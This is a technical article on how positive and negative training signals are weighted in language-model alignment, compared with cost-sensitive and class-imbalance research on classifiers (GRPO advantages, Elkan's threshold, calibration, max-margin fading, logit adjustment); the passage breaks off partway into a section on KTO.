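# Reweighting positive and negative signals in alignment training

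## How good and bad examples are weighted, and what classification research predicts

In alignment training, developers turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers helpfully and declines requests it should decline. In most methods, a person, another model or a checking program judges the model's responses. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make good responses more probable (the positive signal) and bad responses less probable (the negative signal). Each signal can have its own weight, written here as w+ and w−. Often nobody chooses the ratio between the weights, because it is set by a formula adopted for other reasons.

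Classification researchers have faced the same choice for decades. A program that screens X-rays can raise a false alarm or miss a pneumonia, and the second error is far worse. Cost-sensitive learning is the study of how to train or use a classifier when some errors are worse than others. A related field studies class imbalance, where one class has far fewer examples than another. Both fields offer definite predictions about unequal weights, which can be compared with what happens in language models.

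### Learning from judged responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in y. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as this distribution over responses.

The policy learns from two main kinds of judgement. In the first, people or models compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. The reward model gives each response a score r, and its training uses 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)) as the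 predicted probability that response A is preferred to response B. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. In the second kind, a verifier, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution, marks each response 1 or 0.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, writes the updates of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several reinforcement learning methods in the same form, as a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of the response's log-probability. A positive coefficient makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, so reweighting the two signals means changing this coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good responses, fixes the coefficient at 1 and so has no negative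 signal.

In reinforcement learning the expression goes by the name of policy gradient:

∇J = E[ A(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Here J is the quantity to maximize, E is an average over responses sampled from the model, and A is the advantage, the signed weight on one response. A training step runs as follows:

1. Sample several responses (rollouts) to a prompt from the current model.
2. Score each one, which gives a reward r.
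3. Subtract a reference value b, the baseline, so that A = r − b.
4. Multiply each rollout's gradient by its advantage, average, and move the parameters a small way in that direction.

With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and no baseline, wrong answers would contribute no gradient and would lose probability only because correct ones gained it. Subtracting a baseline gives wrong answers a negative advantage. A constant baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own samples, and so does any constant multiple of it.

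Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict it, typically one of comparable size to the policy. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of rollouts by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but a group of eight is easier to follow. Suppose a verifier marks two of the eight correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The positive and negative totals balance. If p is the solve rate, the probability that a rollout is correct, then in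 a large group a correct rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). At a solve rate of 1%, these are about +9.9 and −0.1. GRPO therefore weights the two signals unequally even before any change to w+ or w−, and the rarer outcome always has the larger weight per rollout. When all eight rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

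A common variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO does this because the division biases the gradient estimate.

The last ingredient is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

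J = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The coefficient β sets its strength, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. PPO for language models subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Some developers now omit it, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

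One consequence of this arithmetic separates reinforcement learning from classification. Suppose a correct answer earns w+ and a wrong one loses w−. The expected reward on a prompt is then

w+ · p − w− · (1 − p) = (w+ + w−) · p − w−

and whatever positive values the weights take, the policy with the highest p is best. On fresh samples, unequal weights on raw rewards change the average size of the step and leave its direction alone. Paying 1 and 0 has the same expected gradient as paying 0 and −1. If the weights multiply GRPO's normalized advantages instead, a short calculation shows that each prompt's expected push toward a higher p is proportional to

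(w+ · (1 − p) + w− · p) / √(p(1 − p))

so a larger w+ makes prompts the model mostly fails count for more, and a larger w− does the same for prompts it mostly solves.

Weights can still matter in other ways. Real groups are small, and a weight on the rare outcome amplifies their noise. Larger rewards also make the KL penalty relatively weaker. On-policy training uses the current model's own samples, while off-policy training uses stored responses from another or earlier model. Off-policy training breaks the cancellation because the average of ∇ log π is no longer zero. A third possible outcome, such as declining to answer, makes the ratio of reward to penalty decisive again, and Chow's rule is the classical result on when a classifier should abstain in this way.

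### The cost threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the field's central result. Suppose a case has true probability q of being positive, a false positive costs C_FP, a false negative costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing.

- Predicting positive is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) · C_FP.
- Predicting negative is wrong with probability q, so its expected cost is q · C_FN.

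Positive is the cheaper prediction when (1 − q) · C_FP < q · C_FN. Collecting the terms in q gives

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a missed pneumonia that is 99 times as costly as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, so the classifier should flag any patient with more than a 1% chance of the disease. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both would not change any decisions. The rule often favours the less probable answer. For example, Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

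Ordinary classifiers label an example positive when its predicted probability of being positive is at least 0.5. A developer can make one behave as if this threshold were t by changing either the threshold itself or the training data. Elkan proved that the second method requires multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t), which is 1/99 for t = 0.01. If the learning algorithm accepts weights, the developer can instead give each negative example a weight of 1/99, or equivalently give each positive example a weight of 99.

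### What a weight does to a probability

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Now multiply the loss on positive examples by w. If the model predicts s for cases whose true probability is q, its expected loss is

−w · q · log s − (1 − q) · log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives w·q/s = (1 − q)/(1 − s), and solving for s gives the best prediction:

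s = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and w = 9, this is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5, so even a perfectly trained model assigns a probability of 0.5 to something that happens one time in ten. Autor and colleagues derive the same expression for any number of classes.

| True probability q | Best prediction, w = 1 | Best prediction, w = 9 | Best prediction, w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
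| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the column for w = 1, s equals q, which is why unweighted cross-entropy tends toward the true probabilities. In the other columns, the weight multiplies the odds, q/(1 − q), by w. Dividing the odds of s by w recovers the original probability, q = s/(s + w(1 − s)). The weight doesn't change the order of the cases, and s crosses 0.5 exactly where q crosses 1/(1 + w), which for w = 99 is the pneumonia threshold of 0.01. So, for a model that can learn the true probabilities, weighting in training and moving the threshold afterwards produce identical decisions, but weighting distorts the reported probabilities.

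Resampling fits the same account. Nine copies of every positive example add up to the same total loss as one copy with a weight of nine. The general statement, which Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive, concerns a loss ℓ averaged over a training distribution a when the distribution of interest is b:

E_a[ (b/a) · ℓ ] = Σ a · (b/a) · ℓ = Σ b · ℓ = E_b[ ℓ ]

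If examples are sampled with probability a, weighting each one by b/a gives the same expected average as sampling with probability b, because the a's cancel. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) treats resampling and reweighting as two uses of this identity.

Reweighting and resampling are equivalent only in expectation. One example with a weight of 99 produces a single huge step, while 99 copies produce many ordinary steps spread over the run. Discarding common examples also loses information that giving them a small weight would keep. Some resampling methods aren't equivalent to reweighting even in expectation. SMOTE, the best-known way of enlarging a rare class, creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, which changes where the positives lie as well as their number. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tried to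 undo SMOTE's effect with the closed-form correction for a changed class balance, but calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. A correction fitted to held-out data reduced it to 0.026.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the claims it gives 70%, about 70% are true. The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares two averages in each bin m, which holds n_m of the predictions:

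ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |observed frequency in bin m − mean prediction in bin m|

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap between each prediction s_i and its outcome y_i, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (s_i − y_i)²

If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and nothing in the data tells them apart, an unweighted model gives every patient a probability of 0.1, for an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09. With w = 9, the model gives everyone 0.5, which raises the ECE to 0.4 and the Brier score to 0.25. ECE doesn't measure how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones, so the unweighted model is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the ill. Researchers therefore also report a ranking measure, usually ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Both models have a ROC-AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

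Balancing classes also affects ranking and calibration differently in real data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, first with the original class proportions and then with the classes balanced to 1:1 in three ways. Balancing lowered ROC-AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and worsened Brier scores by 0.029 to 0.080.

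Class weights did much less harm in the experiments of Liu, who trained two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets. Average ECE rose only from 0.052 to 0.058. On a dataset with 70 negatives per positive, it rose from 0.008 to 0.009, although the formula above, with w = 70, turns a typical case's 1.4% into about 50%. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data and not from reweighting the loss. That is hard to reconcile with the result of random oversampling on the same dataset, which copied positives until the classes balanced and reached an ECE of only 0.010. More likely, these ensembles, whose trees had no depth limit, could fit nearly every training example, which left few errors for the weights to trade off. Random undersampling, which discarded most of the negatives, did raise ECE on that dataset, to 0.395. But it left only about 50 training examples, and the control run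 meant to isolate the effect of size was also balanced, so it can't separate the effect of the small sample from that of the changed class ratio.

### Six predictions

The classification literature supports six predictions about unequal weights, some much more firmly than others.

1. A weight moves the decision point by a known amount. If positives count w times as much, a model that decides at 0.5 behaves like an unweighted model that decides at 1/(1 + w). For a language model this would mean that a developer who charges more for wrong answers, or for harmful compliance, can compute in advance how much more cautious the model will become.

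2. A weight distorts probabilities by a known and reversible amount. The odds come out w times too high, and dividing by w repairs them. The repair needs a pure change of weight; invented examples, as with SMOTE, defeat it.

3. Training unweighted and adjusting afterwards does at least as well. This was Elkan's own advice: learn from the data as given, then apply the costs to the estimated probabilities. One trained model can then serve any set of costs. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, found that a tuned threshold beat SMOTE by about 0.04 on the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies, for random forests and gradient boosting alike. Autor and colleagues argue for something stronger, that weights can damage learning itself. Once a heavy weight has pushed nearly every prediction for the favoured class close to 1, better evidence about a case hardly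 lowers the loss, so gradient descent has little reason to find that evidence.

4. Weights lose their effect once a model fits all its training data. Weights settle which errors a model makes when it must make some. A network that classifies every training example correctly has no such trade-off to settle. It can go on lowering its loss by making its outputs more extreme, and in the linear case theorists have proved that the boundary then settles midway between the nearest examples of the two classes. Its place depends on where those examples lie and not on how much they weigh. Byrd and Lipton saw the same fading in image and text networks.

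5. Weights inverse to class counts offset imbalance. If positives are one example in a hundred, weighting each one 99 times makes the two classes pull equally hard. The motive, as Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*, explain it, is that models do well where data are plentiful and badly where they are scarce, and the scarce cases are often the important ones. GRPO applies exactly this scheme within each prompt: the ratio of its two advantages, (1 − p)/p, is the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones.

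6. Weights that follow an example's difficulty help under extreme imbalance. When easy examples outnumber hard ones by thousands to one, their small losses add up and drown the rest. Focal loss, a method from object detection, shrinks each example's loss as the model becomes more confident of the right answer. Such weights change during training, while class counts stay put.

Some of these predictions conflict, most sharply the exact shifts in the first two and the fading in the fourth. The formula wq/(wq + 1 − q) assumes that the model has found the best prediction for each true probability, which a network that has memorized its training set has not done. The same weight of 9 might move the decision point by the full computed amount, by part of it, or hardly at all, depending on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restores some of the effect, but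 they saw no principled way to choose its strength. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that a linear model still leaned toward the heavier class at the end of training when it could not separate the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites later work in which larger models responded less to weights than smaller ones, and other work in which altered loss functions restored an effect.

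The advice to adjust afterwards also conflicts with both schemes for imbalance. If moving the threshold has the same effect as weighting, inverse-count weights are an indirect way of moving it. One argument for the weights is that a rare class needs more of the gradient to be learned at all. But Intharah and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which networks learned their internal features from the original, unbalanced data, and only the final classifying layer was retrained on balanced samples. The features were at least as good as those learned with rebalancing throughout. The advice does not hold for a model too simple to represent the true probabilities, because such a model has to make errors somewhere, and where it makes them should depend on how harmful each kind of error is.

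Adjusting the balance after training also requires a score to adjust. A classifier outputs a probability, so a developer can move its cut-off without retraining, but a policy outputs text. A threshold on a score could perhaps control refusal or abstention. There is no obvious equivalent for the general quality of an essay, so a developer who wants a different balance there may have to train for it.

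Difficulty weights depend on the model's current output, so dividing by w no longer recovers the true probability. Even so, Kimura and Hino list down-weighting well-classified examples among the methods for improving calibration, because it restrains overconfidence. Weighting by difficulty can also conflict with weighting by class count, since a rare class that is easy to classify would get a small weight under the first and a large weight under the second. And some examples are hard because their labels are wrong, so weighting by difficulty also gives more weight to those errors.

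## Image classifiers trained with unequal class weights

Image classifiers are well suited to testing the predictions because experimenters know every right answer and can set the weights exactly. In one experiment on deep networks, heavy weights made the networks worse even when errors were scored with those same weights, while in another the weights eventually made almost no difference. The two results mostly concern different stages of training, and both are relevant to language models.

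### Weighted training against adjustment afterwards

Autor and colleagues tested what they call the aligned learning premise, which is that if people mind some errors more than others, a model trained on a loss with the same priorities should serve them better.

The chest X-ray experiments used 91,324 images from a public collection, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. A 121-layer convolutional network was trained for 40 epochs (full passes through the training data), starting from parameters learned on everyday photographs. In each experiment, one disease counted 99 times as much as any other class. Pneumonia, the main example, made up only 0.3% of the training images. The test was repeated with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The extra weight went to the class that was hardest for the model, which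 was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

They compared two procedures, with five runs of each:

- Weighted training minimized the weighted cross-entropy directly.
- Adjustment afterwards trained with no weights, then multiplied each predicted probability by its class weight and rescaled the results to sum to 1. This is the many-class version of wq/(wq + 1 − q).

Autor and colleagues then evaluated both procedures by their weighted loss on new images, which only weighted training was designed to minimize. A weight of 99 would also increase the loss and therefore the size of the training steps. To prevent this, they scaled the weights so that a model that always predicted the class frequencies would have the same loss with or without the weights. On CIFAR-10, each cat image then has a weight of about 9.2 and every other image about 0.09.

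Their other measure, classification utility, depends only on the final label. A correct answer scores the weight of its class, and a wrong one scores zero. The table gives Autor and colleagues' averages over five runs.

| Class with the 99:1 weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
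| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training every time, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. For every class except infiltration, the worst run adjusted after training beat the best run of weighted training. Weighting classes inversely to their frequency, the usual remedy for imbalance, also did worse than adjusting afterwards, with a loss of 0.723 against 0.696.

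The differences in utility are much smaller. A label changes only when a probability crosses a decision boundary, so a model's probabilities can be clearly worse while its decisions stay nearly the same. The pneumonia figure is also noisy. If pneumonia was as rare in the test images as in the training images, only about 55 test images showed it. Each run's score comes from the point in training where the model did best on the test images, which makes both procedures look better than they are.

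The weights were still useful. For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted models without any adjustment, and these did worse than the weighted models on both measures. Unweighted training with adjustment did best, followed by weighted training, then unweighted training without adjustment. On this evidence, a developer who cannot adjust a model's outputs should train with the weights.

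### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by splitting a classifier's task into choosing, which means turning a given probability of disease into an output, and learning, which means finding features in the image that separate the sick from the healthy. A weight of 99 gives the right incentive for choosing, but it can weaken the incentive for learning.

Unequal class weights can shrink the proportional drop in loss that a network gets from discovering a useful feature. Suppose each patient in a group has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the network discovers a feature that splits the group into equal halves with chances of 30% and 70%. Without weights, the lowest achievable loss falls from 0.693 to 0.611, a drop of 12%. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, it falls from 2.80 to 2.63, or 6%. The weighted network's outputs barely change, because it was already giving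 everyone a probability of 0.990 and now gives the two halves 0.977 and 0.996. Raising both weights wouldn't help, because developers would have to shrink the training steps to match. If only one class has any weight, the network can reach zero loss by always predicting that class, without learning to tell the classes apart.

Weighting doesn't flatten incentives at every probability. Autor and colleagues note that weights raise the marginal reward for learning when probabilities are extreme. In the two-class case, before any rescaling, weighting multiplies the reward for a fine distinction between patients near true probability q by w/(wq + 1 − q). With w = 99, that factor is about 2 at q = 0.5 but about 77 at q = 0.003. If the disease has a base rate of 0.3% and the weights are rescaled as in the experiment, weighting increases the reward for distinctions among patients with a risk below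 about 2% and reduces it for patients at higher risk. Most X-rays probably fall below 2% for pneumonia. The real task had many classes, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that flattened incentives are not the whole explanation.

Noise probably contributed too. The training set had fewer than 200 pneumonia images, and the network trained on batches of 16, so only about one batch in twenty contained a case. Those few batches produced unusually large updates. Rescaling the weights equalizes the average loss at the start of training, but not its variability. On CIFAR-10 the batches were larger and each had around 50 cats, so this noise matters less. But cats carried 92% of the total weight there, so the network learned little from the other nine-tenths of the images.

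Autor and colleagues considered a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They rejected it because unweighted training without adjustment did worse than weighted training. That rejection seems too quick, because the two kinds of training estimate different probabilities, and one can estimate its own target more precisely while still scoring badly on the other's. The weighted loss also can't show whether a network learned less or only became badly calibrated, since either would raise it. A ranking measure such as ROC-AUC would help distinguish the two.

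Clinical data suggest that balancing the classes harms calibration more than learning. In the datasets of Andersen and colleagues, it barely changed ranking but clearly worsened Brier scores. The balanced models were nearly as good as the originals for a doctor who only needs to know which patients to see first, but much worse for one who tells a patient "your risk is 20%" or treats everyone above a fixed risk. Neither result supports weighting as a way to learn more about a rare condition.

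The damage may also depend on the number of classes. Three of the four economists had earlier studied pneumonia detection as a two-class problem and found only small effects. Autor and colleagues infer that the damage grows with the task's complexity, but two comparisons are weak evidence for a trend.

### Why weights fade

In the pneumonia runs, the best results came within the first ten epochs. Byrd and Lipton trained for 1,000 epochs. They trained a plain convolutional network on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, using 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256, with nine random starts for each. Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs followed the weights. By the end, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

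The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Among networks with the same weights but different random starts, the figure was 78%. Changing the ratio of the weights by a factor of 65,536 thus altered the labels no more than changing the random seed did. (The comparison is slightly generous to this conclusion, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine starts, which removes some randomness.)

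The reason is that gradient descent keeps enlarging the outputs of a network that already classifies all its training examples correctly. Let R be the overall scale of the outputs, and let m_i be the margin of example i, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary once that scale is divided out. When R·m_i is large, the weighted loss on the example is close to

w_i · exp(−R·m_i) = exp(−R · (m_i − log(w_i)/R))

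A weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by log(w_i)/R. For a weight of 256, the logarithm is about 5.5, so the shift is 0.55 when R is 10 and 0.0055 when R is 1,000. As R grows, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss, whatever their weights, and the boundary moves to the max-margin solution, where the smallest margin is as large as possible.

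The same formula accounts for most of what Byrd and Lipton found about other training choices:

- L2 regularization, the penalty on large parameters that restored some of the weights' effect, keeps R from growing.
- Early stopping ends training while R is still small, so the weights still count.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, puts no limit on R. Weights faded with dropout as they did without it.

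The effect of batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, is harder to explain. Class weights still affected a residual network that used it after 1,000 epochs, and the effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. Batch normalization restrains the scale of most layers, but the network's final outputs still grew large, and they could only speculate about the mechanism.

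One could object that cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, so the ideal answer should not depend on the weights. Byrd and Lipton tested this by giving 5% of the training images the wrong label. A clear picture of a cat then has a 5% chance of being labeled "dog", or odds of 1 to 19. By the classical formula, any weight on dogs above 19 should make the network call every image a dog. The network did not do this, because it memorized the wrong labels along with the right ones, leaving no training errors for the weights to balance. The first prediction, that a weight moves the decision point by a known amount, therefore fails in this experiment.

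Unlike weighting, subsampling had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed training images from one class, the networks favoured the other class, and weights chosen to offset the imbalance did not correct this. Weighting and resampling are equivalent on average, but the max-margin solution depends on where the examples lie. A copied image lies at the same point as the original, so the effect of copying should fade just as the effect of weighting does. Removing images can eliminate those nearest the boundary, which moves the boundary permanently.

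In the small 2025 replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, weights of up to 128:1 lost their effect by about epoch 230 with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and L2 regularization restored some of it. With unequal numbers, up to 16:1, the weights didn't correct the imbalance, with or without L2 regularization. Developers therefore can't count on regularization to make class weights work on imbalanced data, which is what the weights are meant for.

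Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear model trained on separable data approaches the same max-margin boundary under any bounded weights. Convergence can be very slow. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving its value at 1,000 steps would require training for a million steps in total. The weights affect only a constant in the bound, which is smaller when the weights concentrate on the examples nearest the boundary. Good weights therefore speed up learning without changing the final boundary. When the classes overlap and a linear model has to make errors, the weights have a permanent effect on the boundary.

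Xu and colleagues extended the max-margin result to neural networks with very weak regularization. In their toy example, weights that a second model learned during training first grew larger for hard examples and then flattened toward a single constant. Stronger regularization keeps weights effective, but Xu and colleagues caution that it also changes the margins, so the network may not generalize better.

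### Corrections inside the loss

If multiplying the loss by a weight has little lasting effect, a developer can instead change the scores used to compute the loss. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) worked on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have very few. They wanted a low balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

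The best prediction for this goal is the class with the highest P(y|x)/f_y, where f_y is the frequency of class y in the training data. A network computes a raw score z_y for each class, called a logit, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(z_y). Dividing a probability by f_y is thus the same as subtracting log f_y from the logit, and the rule becomes:

predict the class with the highest z_y − τ · log f_y

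This rule is optimal when τ = 1 and the probabilities are accurate. At that setting, it raises the logit of a class that makes up 1% of the data by 3.9 relative to a class that makes up 50%. The adjustment needs no retraining. Alternatively, the developer can add τ · log f_y to each logit during training and leave it out when predicting. The added term lowers the scores of rare classes relative to common ones during training, so the network has to learn higher logits for rare classes to compensate.

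Menon and colleagues compared the two versions on four datasets. The table shows balanced error in percent, where lower is better. "LT" marks a dataset with an artificially long tail.

| Dataset | No correction | After training, τ = 1 | After training, best τ | Inside the loss, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.16 | 22.60 | 19.08 | 22.33 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.64 | 58.24 | 57.90 | 56.11 |
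| ImageNet-LT | 53.11 | 49.66 | 49.56 | 48.89 |
| iNaturalist | 38.66 | 33.98 | 33.80 | 33.64 |

At τ = 1, the correction inside the loss beat correction after training on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. *Training Overparameterized Models with Nondecomposable Objectives* (2021) likewise found that modified losses compared favourably with correction after training and clearly beat reweighting. These results only seem to contradict Autor and colleagues. The handicapped logits, z_y + log f_y, go through ordinary unweighted cross-entropy, so the network still learns the true probabilities of the original data, and only the final prediction leaves out the offset. The method is closer to unweighted training with a built-in adjustment than to weighted training, and it doesn't flatten the reward for learning.

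The choice of τ mattered more than the choice of method on CIFAR-10-LT, where tuning it removed another 3.5 points of error. Menon and colleagues point out that neural networks often report inaccurate probabilities, which is why τ = 1 isn't always best. The advice to adjust afterwards thus depends on calibration, or on held-out data with which to repair it. (The tuned figures use the best possible τ, chosen in hindsight.)

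Additive offsets should fade as well. In the late phase of training an offset ι inside the loss has the same effect as a weight of exp(ι), so its influence also shrinks as R grows. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proved this for linear models on separable data and proposed the vector-scaling loss, which adds a multiplicative factor. For two classes, with y equal to +1 or −1 and a single logit z, it is

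loss = w_y · log(1 + exp(ι_y − Δ_y · y · z))

The factor Δ_y multiplies the logit, so its effect grows with R instead of fading. A rare class with Δ = 0.5, against 1 for the common class, ends up with twice the margin. Early in training, however, when all the logits are near zero, Δ_y only scales the gradient, so the rare class gets half the weight of the common one. Kini and colleagues therefore use both additive offsets, which help the rare class early on, and multiplicative factors, which set the final boundary.

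Kini and colleagues' results on deep networks only partly follow the theory. On CIFAR-10-LT, where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, plain training reached 71.9% accuracy on balanced test data. Inverse-frequency weights raised this to only 72.6%. Additive offsets reached 80.8%, multiplicative factors 79.6%, and the combination 80.8%. In theory, the effect of the offsets should fade as training continues, but they did as well alone as in the combination, probably because training stopped long before the theoretical limit. Kini and colleagues also tuned their settings on the same balanced test data, which could hide small differences.

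The theory did better on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the bird's habitat. The hard cases are the rare mismatches. Waterbirds on land, for example, made up 1.2% of the training images. After 300 epochs, accuracy on the worst subgroup was 68.1% with plain training, 70.1% with additive offsets, 75.4% with multiplicative factors and 76.7% with both. The proofs cover only linear models with fixed features. Behnia, Kini and colleagues set out to extend the theory to non-linear models in *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data*.

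All these corrections can go wrong in practice, for example by correcting for the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) added balanced sampling to logit adjustment on CIFAR-100-LT. Accuracy rose from 26.1% to 31.4% on the rarest classes, but fell from 62.4% to 48.7% on the most common classes and from 47.2% to 45.0% overall.

Class frequencies may also be the wrong quantity to correct for. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces them with the model's average predictions, which improved existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions a more basic assumption, that a class's training images look like its test images. Twenty pictures of a rare bird may not represent the species, and reweighting them does not add the kinds of pictures that are missing.

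Whether a correction works can also depend on the optimizer. One older correction, applied after training, divides each class's logit by the size of that class's parameters, on the assumption that rare classes have smaller parameters. Menon and colleagues found that this assumption held with momentum-based gradient descent. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, the pattern disappeared or reversed, and the correction stopped working. Developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, so a correction that relies on this kind of optimizer side effect needs checking before it is used on them.

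### What carries over to language models

The fading effect of weights probably matters least for language models, because developers usually fine-tune them for only a few epochs. In Byrd and Lipton's one text experiment, BERT, an early language model, judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. The more extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to converge on the same behaviour, while the usual fine-tuning run lasts three or four. A weight should therefore still have an effect when an ordinary fine-tuning run ends. But the size of that effect depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so the classical formula can't be relied on to give the exact shift. Training for many passes over a small set of stored examples would still make the effect fade.

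Reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts doesn't meet the basic condition for fading, which is a fixed set of examples that the model could separate perfectly. Each training step uses new responses.

The KL penalty resembles L2 regularization in that it stops the outputs from becoming ever more extreme, so the weights keep some influence however long training lasts. But it preserves a different part of them. Suppose a correct answer earns w+, a wrong one loses w−, and the policy is free to take any form. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty then satisfies

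odds of a correct answer = odds under the reference model · exp((w+ + w−)/β)

With β = 0.5 and weights that sum to 1, training multiplies the odds by 7.4. Doubling both weights raises the factor to 55. Moving weight from one signal to the other has no effect if the sum stays the same, whereas in a regularized classifier the ratio of the weights sets the boundary.

The distinction between choosing and learning could carry over more directly, though none of these experiments involved generated text. A model penalized very heavily for one kind of mistake may settle on the same cautious response to almost every prompt, and training would then give it little reward for drawing finer distinctions between prompts. In a classifier that screens prompts, adjusting the scores after training would avoid this problem. Most free-form text has no such score to adjust, so the pneumonia evidence suggests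 that weighted training is the better choice there.

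## KTO, which weights liked and disliked responses separately

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) applies class weights to free-form text more directly than any other preference method. It trains on stored responses labelled liked or disliked, and each label has its own weight. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed it for unpaired feedback, such as ratings of single answers, which DPO can't use. Their rule weights each label by its inverse frequency, with a small adjustment in favour of liked responses. The evidence for this adjustment is weaker than the evidence for inverse-frequency weighting.

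### The loss, term by term

KTO compares the model in training with a reference model, as the KL penalty does. The log-ratio reward is

r = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

and it is positive when training has made the response y more probable. KTO then subtracts a reference point z₀, which is the KL divergence between the two models, or the average of r over responses the trained model would write itself. A logistic function turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

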